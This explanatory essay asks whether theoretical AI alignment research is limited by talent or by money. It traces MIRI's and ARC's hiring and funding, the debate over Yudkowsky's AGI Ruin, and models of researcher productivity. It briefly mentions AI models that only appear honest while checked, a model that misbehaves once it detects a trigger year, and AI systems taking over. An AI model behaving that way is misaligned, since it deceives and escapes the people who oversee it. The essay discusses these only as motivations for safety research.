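# Is theoretical alignment research limited by people or by money?

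## What does it mean to say that people, not money, limit theoretical alignment research?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people who make and use them intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames it as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" This is difficult because developers train a model on its visible behaviour, so a model that has learned to be honest can earn the same score as one that has learned to look honest while people are checking.

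Most alignment researchers work on the kind of models that companies already build. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley non-profit, in 2021, surveys their work in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Some study how training produces good or bad behaviour, so that developers can adjust it. Others build controls to stop a misbehaving model from doing damage, or tests that expose the misbehaviour. Christiano thinks well of this work, but guesses there is a 20–30% chance that, before AI becomes broadly superhuman, existing methods will break down, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without the system taking over.

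A much smaller group of researchers pursues a complete-solution agenda, meaning a research programme that would solve alignment as a whole if it succeeded. Most of them are theorists, who work through mathematics, theoretical computer science or conceptual argument. An unfinished theory may make no model safer, whereas a better monitor makes the next model somewhat safer even if the project stops there. Christiano himself accepts the main argument against the theoretical route. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle and that developers will apply them badly, in which case the effort should go into applying them well.

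The claim that theoretical alignment research lacks people more than money is at least a decade old. In 2015 the careers charity 80,000 Hours reported in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that several major funders, including billionaires, wanted to pay for AI safety research but thought there were too few researchers. The article, which covered AI safety in general, added that higher salaries would not help much because the skills take many years to acquire and few people find the research interesting.

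### Two programmes and the skills they need

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another Berkeley non-profit, announced its theory programme in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) and later named it agent foundations. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it is to be a reasoning, goal-directed agent. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list problems such as logical uncertainty (how a reasoner should weigh mathematical statements it cannot yet prove or refute) and Vingean reflection (how an agent can trust a successor that reasons better than it does). Another problem is that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. AIXI, a well-known mathematical idealisation of a learning agent, is separate from its world and only exchanges actions and observations with it. Wyeth and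 Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to state AIXI's commonly alleged failures precisely and prove that they occur. They work at the University of Waterloo, Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, so people outside MIRI also study the subject. The work requires logic, probability and computability theory, and the patience to work out what the question is before there is anything to prove.

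ARC's theorists want to use the numbers inside a trained neural network to calculate how often it would do something catastrophic. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 99.9% chance of missing the failure. ARC's hope rests on a conjecture called the Matching Sampling Principle, which holds that every type of network has an estimation method that reasons from the network's structure and does at least as well, on average, as running the network on random inputs. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer reports that the group has such a method for the average output of simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because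 training puts structure into the weights, and he says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. If the whole approach worked, developers would train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe was acceptably small.

The skills needed for theoretical alignment research are closer to those of an ordinary mathematics or physics department. In its 2023 notice, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, ARC asked for a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science but did not require experience in alignment. Christiano puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

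### Talent-constrained, funding-constrained and absorptive capacity

80,000 Hours defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would create much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. A field is funding-constrained when suitable researchers or projects go without money. Absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money a group or field can spend in a given period before results per dollar fall sharply.

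One can try to measure the first of these by asking the people in charge what they would trade for a good researcher. 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good one. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two of the four named sums in the millions. These are hypothetical answers from four people in another field. 80,000 Hours also came to think that such answers can mislead, because a group may value a recent recruit very highly and still be right not to hire again, since a hiring round takes time and may fail.

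An organisation can be short of both money and skilled people, or of neither, as 80,000 Hours noted in a later clarification, *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*. Several organisations in the charity's 2018 survey reported neither shortage. They might instead lack management capacity or a clear enough idea of what to do next.

### Five limits that go by the name of talent

"We lack talent" most plainly means that too few people can do the work, but the shortage is often narrower than that. Winer calls the question of what exactly a model should be aligned to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. Thinking about it usefully requires both a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of alignment at large, which he says "don't coexist in many people at the moment". People could presumably learn some of this knowledge. Other parts of the agenda need much less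 preparation. Winer would happily hand the search for new estimation methods to academics, who each already know some class of mathematical function well.

Newcomers also need somebody to learn from. According to the 2023 notice, researchers at ARC worked on their own most of the time and checked in with a research advisor perhaps twice a week. An advisor with eight such researchers would have sixteen meetings a week and little time for their own research. A group without enough advisors can therefore turn away people who would do well under supervision.

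Research funding also depends on people who can decide whom to fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) writes as an employee of Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which expects to move about $1 billion in AI grants this year. He says that when the organisation hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander did not believe this. He named five organisations that he thought could each absorb another $10 million, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions on the advice of temporary staff who investigate applicants for a month or two. lukeprog replied that some groups could use more money, but with a lower return than his team requires, and that others were waiting for a review. The exchange was about AI safety as a whole. The shortage of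 grantmakers may well be worse in theoretical research, since a half-formed mathematical programme is harder to assess than a plan for a training course, but this is an inference, and no one in the exchange gave figures for theory.

A capable researcher who has a funder's confidence still needs a post with a lasting salary, colleagues and perhaps a visa. A shortage of posts apparently did not limit AI safety research in 2015, when 80,000 Hours described two academic centres that had new grants but might not fill their positions. Such a shortage can become the limit when the groups that do a certain kind of work are few and small.

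Of the limits on theoretical alignment research, calendar time is the one money can do least about. Christiano expects that if existing methods break down, researchers will have months or years to find something else, and probably not decades. Someone who needs five years of training will finish too late for a deadline three years away. Adding people doesn't always speed up a group either, because some results depend on earlier ones. How much it helps can vary within a single agenda. Winer describes ARC's search for estimation methods as extremely parallelisable, but says the work on real-world data currently requires too much background to share out.

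### What $10 million buys when eight people clear the bar

Suppose that a donor gives a theory group $10 million. The group finds eight candidates above its hiring bar, the level of expected contribution below which it prefers to leave a post empty. It pays each of them $400,000 a year, the top of the range that ARC advertised in 2023. The salaries come to $3.2 million, and $6.8 million is left over. (Apart from the salary, every figure in this example is invented.)

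The simplest use of $6.8 million is to hire 17 more people at the same pay. The group would then have 25 researchers, including 17 it had judged not worth hiring. If its judgment is sound, the results per dollar drop steeply after the first $3.2 million, which is what people usually mean when they say the field cannot absorb more money.

But the group has other options.

| Use of the money | Extra cost | What it might add |
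|---|---|---|
| Raise all pay to $500,000; one more suitable person joins | $1.3M a year | 1 theorist, at $1.3M |
| Raise all pay to $500,000; four more suitable people join | $2.8M a year | 4 theorists, at $700,000 each |
| Train 20 newcomers for two years at $100,000 a year; one in ten clears the bar | $4M in all | 2 theorists after two years, at $2M each before salary |
| Hire five engineers and managers at $300,000 | $1.5M a year | More research time for the existing eight |

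The first two rows differ only in how many people respond to higher pay (the supply elasticity), and the cost of an extra theorist nearly halves from the first row to the second. It is so high in the first row because the eight existing researchers get the rise too. 80,000 Hours makes the same point with a group of ten: if a 10% rise for everyone attracts one new colleague, that colleague costs about twice the old salary.

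This also shows a weakness in the charity's definition of a talent constraint, which compares an extra worker with a donation equal to that worker's salary. In the first row, the salary is $500,000 but the true cost is $1.3 million, so a group that counts only the salary will overestimate how constrained it is by talent.

Some critics think the shortage of people would end if employers paid enough. Vipul Naik suggested this in 2014, according to the forum encyclopedia entry *constraints on effective altruism*, and *Have You Tried Hiring People?* told charities with unspent billions to "increase the salaries they offer until there are" enough qualified applicants. Both were discussing charities in general. 80,000 Hours replies that higher pay won't attract people who care little about money, and that it can attract people who want the job for the wrong reasons. The second worry has some force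 in theoretical research, where an employer can seldom tell from month to month whether the work is going well. Neither side's argument settles how many people higher pay would attract.

Training also takes time away from research. If each of the 20 newcomers needs a tenth of a senior researcher's time, together they take up the equivalent of two of the eight theorists working full time, a quarter of the group's research for two years. Yet the number eight is partly the result of what earlier donors did. If somebody had funded a similar programme five years earlier, ten or twelve candidates might have cleared the bar this year. Knowing only that eight did, we cannot tell whether money cannot raise the number or came too late.

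### The objection to the question itself

A MIRI staff member who recruited for the institute made a version of this argument in August 2015, in the comments under Wildeford's *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term* (2015), a post on how many altruists should take well-paid jobs and donate. Another commenter had proposed sorting the world's problems into funding-constrained and talent-constrained ones, a model the recruiter thought incorrect and potentially harmful. The recruiter gave the hypothetical example of MIRI looking for a world-class researcher at $50,000 a year and finding none. (MIRI by then paid more than that, though still far less than industry.) A group in that position, the recruiter argued, is short of both talent and money, and an extra dollar helps it only if enough other dollars come with it to make a serious offer.

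The recruiter's other point was about the work that has to come before hiring. MIRI could have drawn candidates from a wider pool by running seminars at Berkeley and Stanford, setting up a programme for visiting professors and postdocs, or employing researchers whose main job was to interest other mathematicians in the work. But an organisation can begin such a programme only if it knows it will have the money to sustain it and to hire the people it attracts. A budget that allows for modest growth each year will pay for the next salary but never for the recruiting. The $10 million above would also fall short, because it would run out well before the trainees had spent a year in their new posts.

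The recruiter was asking for money, which may have influenced the comment, but also admitted that MIRI was then having more trouble finding excellent mathematicians who were excited by its approach than raising funds. The disagreement with 80,000 Hours is therefore smaller than it looks. Both accepted that MIRI lacked people, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged in its article that money can always be converted into talent at some rate. They disagreed about the rate. MIRI's later hiring, when it had more to spend, is one of the few direct tests of who was right.

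## Why might only a few people be able to make progress?

The cost of adding one more theorist depends on how many people could do the work if asked. Some of the best-known alignment researchers think very few could, though for quite different reasons.

### The case in *AGI Ruin*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, set out the most pessimistic view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he says they will have to succeed before a deadline, on the first attempt that matters, and he sees almost nobody who is able to help (points 38 to 41).

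In point 38 he argues that people in AI safety pick problems on which they can appear to succeed, because that gets them papers and funding, whereas they would fail at harder ones. He also thinks the field could not recognise real progress if somebody made it, so a billion extra dollars would produce "mostly noise to drown out what little progress was being made elsewhere".

In point 40, Yudkowsky says that a funder can't pay $5 million each to recognised geniuses from other fields and expect great alignment work. Such people made their names where good and bad results are easy to tell apart, and they may do worse where feedback is slow. They may also have chosen those fields because their talent would show there. The ability he is looking for is rare, so most of them will lack it. They would not know where the real difficulties are, and neither would their funders, unless Yudkowsky evaluated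 everything himself, which he says he lacks the stamina to do.

Points 39 and 41 of Yudkowsky's list are about the ability itself. He writes that he noticed the dangers without anyone arguing him into it, and that he doesn't know how to train this in others. His test for a core alignment researcher is whether the person could have written the list unprompted. Nobody else had written it 21 years after he took up the problem, so he concluded that humanity still had only one person who could. He allowed that somebody might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up.

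These claims call for different remedies. If researchers avoid hard problems because only easy ones get funded, a funder could change that by paying for serious attempts even when they fail. The funder would need people who can tell a serious attempt from a poor one, so the shortage would be of judges rather than researchers. If the ability is unteachable and almost nobody has it, a funder can only search for the few who do.

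Two of Yudkowsky's own remarks weaken the second claim. He concedes that very talented people have better odds than a random stranger if they are interested and have done the reading, especially in their twenties. (He had a little more hope, though not much, for funders who kept large rewards for finished work separate from advance payments to promising people.) In point 43, he describes a world that handles AI better than ours, where half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead "and made real progress there". So he seems to believe that many very good but otherwise ordinary physicists could have contributed, which is hard to reconcile with an ability that only one person has. His view fits better with a field that started late and recruited from too small a pool.

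### How other alignment researchers replied

Christiano rejected the test in point 41 soon afterwards, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). In his view, the list mostly collects points that people had already made, and its selection reflects what Yudkowsky finds important, so other researchers had no particular reason to write it. He cited ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model's answers to users to reflect the information it has. By his count, that report describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*. About half of the ten are also on Yudkowsky's list, and he thinks the other half matter more, if anything.

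Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky was drawing too much from his own experience. He wrote that society had spent very little total effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. If so, MIRI's lack of success is little evidence of how hard alignment is, and even less of what other people could do. Yet he agreed that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the problems that matter most. He attributed this to people drifting towards tractable research and to a lack of concern for the long-term future. A shortage caused by choices like these is easier to change than one caused by a lack of ability.

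A third set of answers comes from *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), in which eight members of the team responded to every point. Point 39, on the ability that Yudkowsky cannot teach, was among the four they disagreed with most. Most of them thought that people could make progress without coming up with all the arguments themselves, and one said that every existing research field shows this. The team was split on points 38 and 41. One member claimed to have often written the arguments on the list that they agreed with. Another mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's test but saw it as one of several things that can lead to real alignment research. On the $5 million geniuses, the only written comment was "Not sure (what have we tried?)".

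That is a small sample from one employer, and some of the eight rated short summaries instead of the original text. They also had a motive to disagree, since Yudkowsky was dismissing most of their field. But he had a motive too, or at least a blind spot, because he was both the judge and the only person he judged to have succeeded. Christiano and the DeepMind team undermined Yudkowsky's evidence that almost no one is able to make progress, but they didn't show that many people are.

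### Work that is hard to measure

Another argument for scarcity rests on the difficulty of supervising research, rather than on anyone's special insight. In the 2022 discussion collected in *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, a commenter named Daniel Kirmani asked why MIRI couldn't turn money into hours of smart people's time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, answered that this works in some fields and not in others. When an employer has an easy metric, it can pay people to raise it with little supervision. In alignment research, somebody has to read each report, check its facts and consider the argument for why it matters. Each new hire adds to this work, which falls to the senior researchers whose time was already scarce.

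Kokotajlo also argued that few people are motivated by money. If a six-figure salary were enough, he said, people who thought AI risk was science fiction would be bringing MIRI proofs that extend its work on logical inductors (its method for handling logical uncertainty) and asking for a job. He had never heard of this happening. However, one commenter asked whether MIRI even had many well-paid vacancies, and another, who had no AI experience, wrote that he might have applied if he had known anyone was paying six figures. The lack of applicants may therefore reflect MIRI's recruiting more than how mathematicians respond to pay.

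His evidence from outside alignment was that small startups sometimes beat corporations that can outspend them many times over, and that governments have tried and failed to build new Silicon Valleys. Both facts show that money alone doesn't produce good work, but they are weaker evidence that able people are scarce. A corporation may have plenty of able engineers and still lose because its managers protect an existing product, and startups also pay for talent, partly in shares.

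Kirmani gave the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs as examples on the other side. He thought that gathering very talented people and telling them to work on something was a fairly good way of getting it done, though gathering them was the hard part. But both examples come from fields where results could be tested, since people could see whether a bomb exploded or measure whether a new device amplified a signal. Yudkowsky's worry about people who are used to quick feedback concerns this difference from alignment research.

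Some kinds of theoretical alignment research are easier to judge than others. ARC's search for estimation methods has a fairly clear test, which is whether a method matches random testing with the same amount of compute. A stranger could pass that test without convincing anybody of their good judgment. Agent foundations is harder to judge, because a mathematician can check a proof about an idealised agent without learning whether the theorem helps anyone build a safe system. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest when the question is what to prove.

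### What a heavy tail implies

Kokotajlo's other explanation was that research ability is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce a large share of all useful results. His rough guess was that the best people are 100 times as productive as those at the 95th percentile, who are ten times as productive as those at the 90th, and so on by factors of ten down to the 80th. He guessed that people below that contribute nothing or do harm.

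The usual model for such differences is the Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of people who produce more than some amount *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest amount anyone produces. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the most productive fraction *p* of people produce a share *p*^(1 − 1/α) of the total. The top 1% produce about 53% of the total if α is 1.16, and 10% if α is 2.

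| Exponent | Share produced by the top 1% | Share produced by the top 10% | Average output in the top 1%, relative to everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 53% | 73% | about 110 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% | about 27 times |
| 2 | 10% | 32% | 11 times |

Kokotajlo's guess is far more extreme than any of these. Output rises a thousandfold between his 80th and 95th percentiles, while the share of people above that level falls only from 20% to 5%. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.2, at which one person would usually produce most of the total in a group of any size. His guess was offhand, but the table shows how much the conclusion depends on it.

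Studies of scientific output find heavy tails, at least in counts of papers. The best known is Alfred Lotka's *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1926), which counted publications in chemistry and physics. It found that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*², so about 60% of authors have published only one. Under this rule, if nobody writes more than 100 papers, the top 1% of authors write about 19% of all papers, a share between those in the last two rows of the table.

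It's doubtful that this carries over to theoretical alignment research. Kokotajlo was talking about usefulness, which paper counts measure poorly. A scientist's output also depends on luck, funding and collaborators, and early success tends to bring more of all three, so output can be more unequal than ability. Kokotajlo also attributed some of the inequality to enormous differences in the importance of research questions, since one good paper on a vital question can be worth more than ten great ones on a middling question. In that case, a merely good researcher could become far more useful with advice on what to work on. The scarce people would then be the advisors, who need not do all the research themselves.

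Suppose research output follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.16, which has a very heavy tail. The top 1% of people who could do the work would then account for more than half of what the whole pool could produce. If a group already employed all of them, each further recruit would add, on average, less than a hundredth of what an existing member does.

However, if the people now in the field are roughly a random draw from those who could be, doubling the field doubles its expected output whatever the exponent, because each newcomer is as likely to be exceptional as those who came earlier. Heavy tails even make it more valuable to try many people. If only the single best contribution counts, as it might with a complete solution to alignment, the best person in a field four times as large will typically be about twice as productive under an exponent of 2, and about 3.3 times as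 productive under an exponent of 1.16.

The argument from heavy tails therefore also has to assume that most of the exceptional people are already working on alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) gives a rough estimate of 300 alignment researchers in the world, against 100,000 people working on making machine learning more capable. If one in 300 alignment researchers were exceptional, and the field had drawn its members at random from the same sort of people, there would be about 330 more exceptional people in machine learning alone, before counting any mathematicians or physicists. The draw was not random, and people who care about a strange, unfashionable problem may also be the ones who are good at it, in which case the true number is lower. But the selection would have to be extremely effective to reduce it to a handful.

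### Finding ten people among a thousand

Even if there are hundreds of able people outside the field, an employer has to recognise them. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a theory group, and ten of them can do the work. A reviewer who judges both able and unable applicants correctly 90% of the time would pass nine of the ten able people and about 99 of the other 990. Only about one in twelve of those who pass would be able to do the work.

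Suppose 10 of a group's 1,000 applicants are able to make progress, and its reviewer judges nine out of ten applicants correctly, whether or not they are able. The reviewer would accept 9 able applicants and 99 others, because there are so many more unable applicants to misjudge. Hiring all 108 at $400,000 a year would cost $43.2 million a year, or $4.8 million for each able person. Employers who have been through this may well conclude that they can't get theorists by spending money.

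A group can reduce this problem if it can get a second opinion. A second reviewer, equally accurate and independent of the first, would cut the 108 to about eight able people and ten unable ones. A third would leave about seven able people and one unable. These later rounds need only 126 more reviews in total, because the first reviewer has already rejected nearly 900 applications. But the three rounds together would reject about three of the ten able people.

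All of this assumes that the reviewers make different mistakes. If the second reviewer learned the subject from the first, they may share blind spots, and then most of the 99 would pass again. This is a real danger in a small field, where the senior people have often worked together. The accuracy of 90% may also be too generous. If funders cannot tell good work from bad, as Yudkowsky claims, they are right only half the time. A reviewer with that accuracy would pass five able people and 495 unable ones, the same proportion as among the applicants. But if 100 of the 1,000 applicants were able, half of the people shortlisted by a single reviewer at 90% would be able. Nobody in these exchanges estimated how accurate real reviewers are, or how many applicants are able.

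A group can also look at people's work before committing to them. Paying all 108 people $25,000 each for a three-month trial would cost $2.7 million, or $300,000 for each able person on the list. Judging the work would be a bigger obstacle than paying the salaries, because someone senior would have to read what all 108 people produce, and three months may be too short to tell a deep idea from a confused one.

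Kirmani suggested that an employer could reduce the amount of reading by having people produce a lot of alignment research, checking a small random sample very carefully, and paying everyone whose work was sampled according to its quality. This would discourage people from submitting bad work, but it works poorly when the value of research is heavy-tailed. If the employer checks one report in ten and almost all the value is in one report, there is a 90% chance that the employer never reads it. A larger reward can keep the author motivated despite those odds, but it doesn't get the idea to anyone who would use it. Random checks would work better in a part of the field where most competent work has some value.

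The people involved disagree about whether judging has to be this hard. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that checking research is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. He was discussing proposals by AI systems, but the same reasoning would apply to proposals by job applicants. He also conceded that for some of the highest-level questions in alignment, people will have to rely on careful reasoning more than on experiments, because it is possible to build a profitable AI system without answering them. Complete-solution agendas try to answer those questions, so the exception may cover a good part of the theoretical work.

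### Could anyone show that the claim is wrong?

Poor work by a newcomer supports the view that few people have the ability, but if others admire the work, somebody who holds that view can answer that the field doesn't recognise real progress, as Yudkowsky says in point 38. It is difficult to think of a result that would count against him unless he judged the work to be good himself. He could still be right, but the absence of counterexamples should carry little weight, since he decides what counts as one.

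Christiano made a more general complaint in 2022. He said that if the last 20 years had really confirmed Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people who don't share them, and he offered to compete on any questions Yudkowsky chose. The pseudonymous writer lc reassessed the list in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* and concluded that Christiano's forecasts had held up better and that Yudkowsky had often been the only party to the debate not making testable predictions. One commenter replied that the gap was not large, because Christiano had been wrong too. None of this tested points 38 to 41, which lc declined to judge, explaining that someone outside the field wouldn't have the experience to dispute them.

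A field can also seem short of talent when it isn't, if senior researchers recognise good work only in their own approach. With 100 able theorists spread evenly over ten approaches, and one such senior researcher in each, every senior researcher would find ten able people and think the other 90 were wasting their time. All ten would sincerely report a severe shortage to a funder who asked them for advice. Their reports would be much the same if there were 1,000 able theorists.

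Real alignment research resembles this to some extent. Yudkowsky and Christiano had both worked on the problem for years, yet only about half of Christiano's ten difficulties appeared on Yudkowsky's list. The eight people at DeepMind were on the same team and still disagreed about whether the field was working on the right problems. But a lack of agreed standards can just as easily hide a real shortage, because people who publish steadily on the wrong questions make the supply of researchers look healthy. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that few researchers work effectively on the central problems, which is some evidence of a shortage because the two disagreed about so much else.

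A fairer test would not be very expensive. A funder could ask senior researchers from several schools of thought to grade anonymized work by newcomers and established theorists. If the graders disagreed widely, the claim that only a few people can do this work would mostly reflect who was grading. If they agreed, and the newcomers still did badly after two or three years of paid work, Yudkowsky's position would look much stronger.

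Such a test would need a fair number of newcomers. Suppose that one in 20 established mathematicians would do important alignment work if somebody paid them to work on it for several years. A funder who tried ten of them would have a 60% chance of finding none, and might well conclude that mathematicians can't do alignment. With 60 of them, that chance would be about 5%.

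## What happened when MIRI had money to hire?

A MIRI recruiter argued in 2015 that the institute could find more mathematicians if it had enough sustained funding to look for them. Over the next five years, MIRI's spending rose from $1.65 million a year to more than $7 million. How it used the money provides some evidence about whether the recruiter was right, although most of the people it hired were not mathematicians.

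### Short of money in 2016

In late 2016 MIRI described itself as "still fairly funding-constrained". It had seven technical researchers and spent $1.73 million that year. Its autumn fundraiser brought in $589,248 against a target of $750,000, and donors made up the difference only in November and December. But MIRI finished the year under budget because it had taken on fewer researchers than planned, and one employee told donors that technical writing was among the main bottlenecks.

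Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, told a funder that he would stop fundraising once MIRI had $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. MIRI would put any further money into prizes for open technical questions. By its own estimate, then, MIRI could absorb about twice what it was spending.

Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, considered paying for most of this growth. With $1.5 million a year for two years, MIRI could have hired four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 instead, mainly because it doubted the value of the research. Its review was unusually thorough. Its staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the agent foundations agenda. Four technical advisors, including Christiano and Dario Amodei (now head of the AI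 company Anthropic), reviewed recent MIRI work, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, so that the reviewers could judge what another recruit might contribute. Most reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared all of it to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisors added that a supervised student would have produced substantially more in that time. If they were right, MIRI's recruits lacked guidance at least as much as ability.

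MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed, whether or not the work was good, without much more discussion than they had time for. A MIRI employee later conceded that some of the results were easy to prove, one of them in less than a week, but said the achievement was working out what to look for. Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about the work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that few people were clearly qualified to assess it, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for making a grant at all.

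Whether MIRI was funding-constrained in 2016 therefore depends on who is judging. MIRI wanted to fill posts it had no money for, but its most important potential funder, which had the money, thought that funding another four to six people to do this kind of theory would be a poor use of it.

### Ten hires in two years

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, raising its support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. The main reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), was one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, written by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with those qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. Its advisors' opinions on balance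 still left it sceptical, but it now thought there was a real chance that the work would prove extremely valuable.

Other donors gave generously too, partly because cryptocurrency prices were at a peak in December 2017. In its appeal that month, MIRI (2017) announced that it would try to hire around ten research staff over the next two years. It was spending about $1.9 million a year, less than it had forecast in April, because the departure of researchers had made the team grow more slowly than planned. It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019.

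MIRI planned for most of the ten to be software engineers. It wrote that hiring on this scale was not easy, but was much easier now that it wanted top engineers to help with experiments, and not only "productive pure researchers who can work with a high degree of independence". It would still hire such researchers when it could find them. Soares had earlier estimated that MIRI could use at most $3–4 million, assuming a team of theorists. MIRI now expected to pass that ceiling quickly because it was also looking for engineers.

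The engineers were to work on a research programme that MIRI had begun that year. Developers build today's AI systems by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors, so nobody designs the reasoning that results. MIRI was looking for a different foundation, one whose workings people could understand from the start, and the search required it to write a lot of software. MIRI explained in its *2018 Update* (2018) why it would share less of its research by default, and asked software engineers to apply.

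By November 2018, MIRI had gained two research staff (MIRI 2018). It still called hiring ten "doable (though ambitious)" and stressed that its engineers needed the ability of a strong Google programmer, but no doctorate or previous research experience. Around the same time, a MIRI employee wrote that it would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but would probably manage about ten in the following year. When someone later asked why only two seemed to have joined since then, the employee replied that the number was around five and that MIRI had not yet announced some of them.

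| Year | MIRI's spending | Research staff added since December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.73M | |
| 2017 | $2.1M | |
| 2018 | $3.75M | 3 |
| 2019 | about $6M | 8 |
| 2020 | just over $7.4M | 9 in February, before departures |

MIRI almost reached its hiring target, making most of the hires in the second year. At the end of 2019, it had eight more research staff than two years before, and a ninth was due in February, which would bring the team to 20 (MIRI 2019). It planned to add another ten by the end of 2021.

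### What the extra money bought

MIRI spent nearly $1 million more in 2018 than it had projected. In its review of that year, MIRI listed what the extra money had paid for. About $170,000 went to nine interns, whom it could now offer competitive wages. It wanted to hire three of them and had made formal offers to two. Securing and renovating a new office cost around $300,000. MIRI also raised the pay of existing staff who had accepted low salaries to help the institute. It ran a series of free workshops for computer scientists, and one participant joined MIRI full-time that year.

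In 2019 MIRI spent about $3.9 million more than in 2017 and had eight more researchers, which comes to nearly $490,000 a year for each additional researcher. Open Philanthropy's rejected grant in 2016 had implied $250,000 to $375,000. The figures are only roughly comparable, since the larger one includes the offices, the workshops and the raises. But a growing group has to pay for those too, so a donor who counted only salaries would have greatly underestimated the cost of adding a researcher at MIRI.

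MIRI was also hiring theorists for agent foundations in 2018, but "at a much slower pace", and it generally chose people it already knew. It advised candidates to discuss alignment problems on online forums such as Less Wrong, join local study groups, or come to its events, which included a summer fellows programme. This let MIRI see how people thought before hiring them, but it would miss mathematicians who had never heard of Less Wrong or didn't want to spend their free time there.

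MIRI published one measure of its progress on theory. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, forecast the year's progress in five areas on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest. He later scored the published results, which matched his forecast in two areas and fell short in three. For the study of how an agent can model a world that contains it, he predicted a 3 and gave a 1. MIRI warned that these scores were not a good guide to its overall progress, because more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected.

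Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money without becoming much more convinced. In February 2019 it made a two-year grant of $2.65 million, including a later top-up. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee had set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. It gave the same explanation for a $7.7 million grant in 2020. Its four general grants since 2016 totaled about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy evidently still had the reservations it had in 2016, but they no longer kept MIRI from hiring.

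### "Largely failed"

In December 2019, Soares reported that progress on the new programme was steady but slower than expected, and that he was disappointed to have spent so much time clearing up his own confusion. MIRI still said that more researchers and engineers would speed up the work. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

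Soares was uncertain why. He thought the cause might be poor execution, the difficulty of the subject, or a mistake in the theory behind the project. He also felt that he and his colleagues were moving too slowly, given how soon he expected very capable AI. He did not list a shortage of researchers as a possible cause, although poor execution could include hiring the wrong ones. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments.

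MIRI wasn't short of money when this happened. It had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It decided against a winter fundraiser because it wanted firmer plans to show donors first, and it did not hold another until late 2025.

MIRI continued to support agent foundations and some other research on a smaller scale. An employee who later explained its hiring priorities ranked people who could generate promising new alignment ideas far above everyone else, and said they seemed rare. MIRI would also welcome people who could run a project without constant correction from its leaders, which the employee compared to finding good founders for a company. The employee thought it would be crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas had a shred of hope. By then MIRI considered itself limited by a shortage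 of talent, at least as its leaders judged what was promising.

### The theory team leaves in 2024

MIRI's leaders then gave up on research as their main strategy. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said its top priority was now public communication and policy change, because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. One staff member disagreed with the change on record, saying that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that it should keep a substantial focus there.

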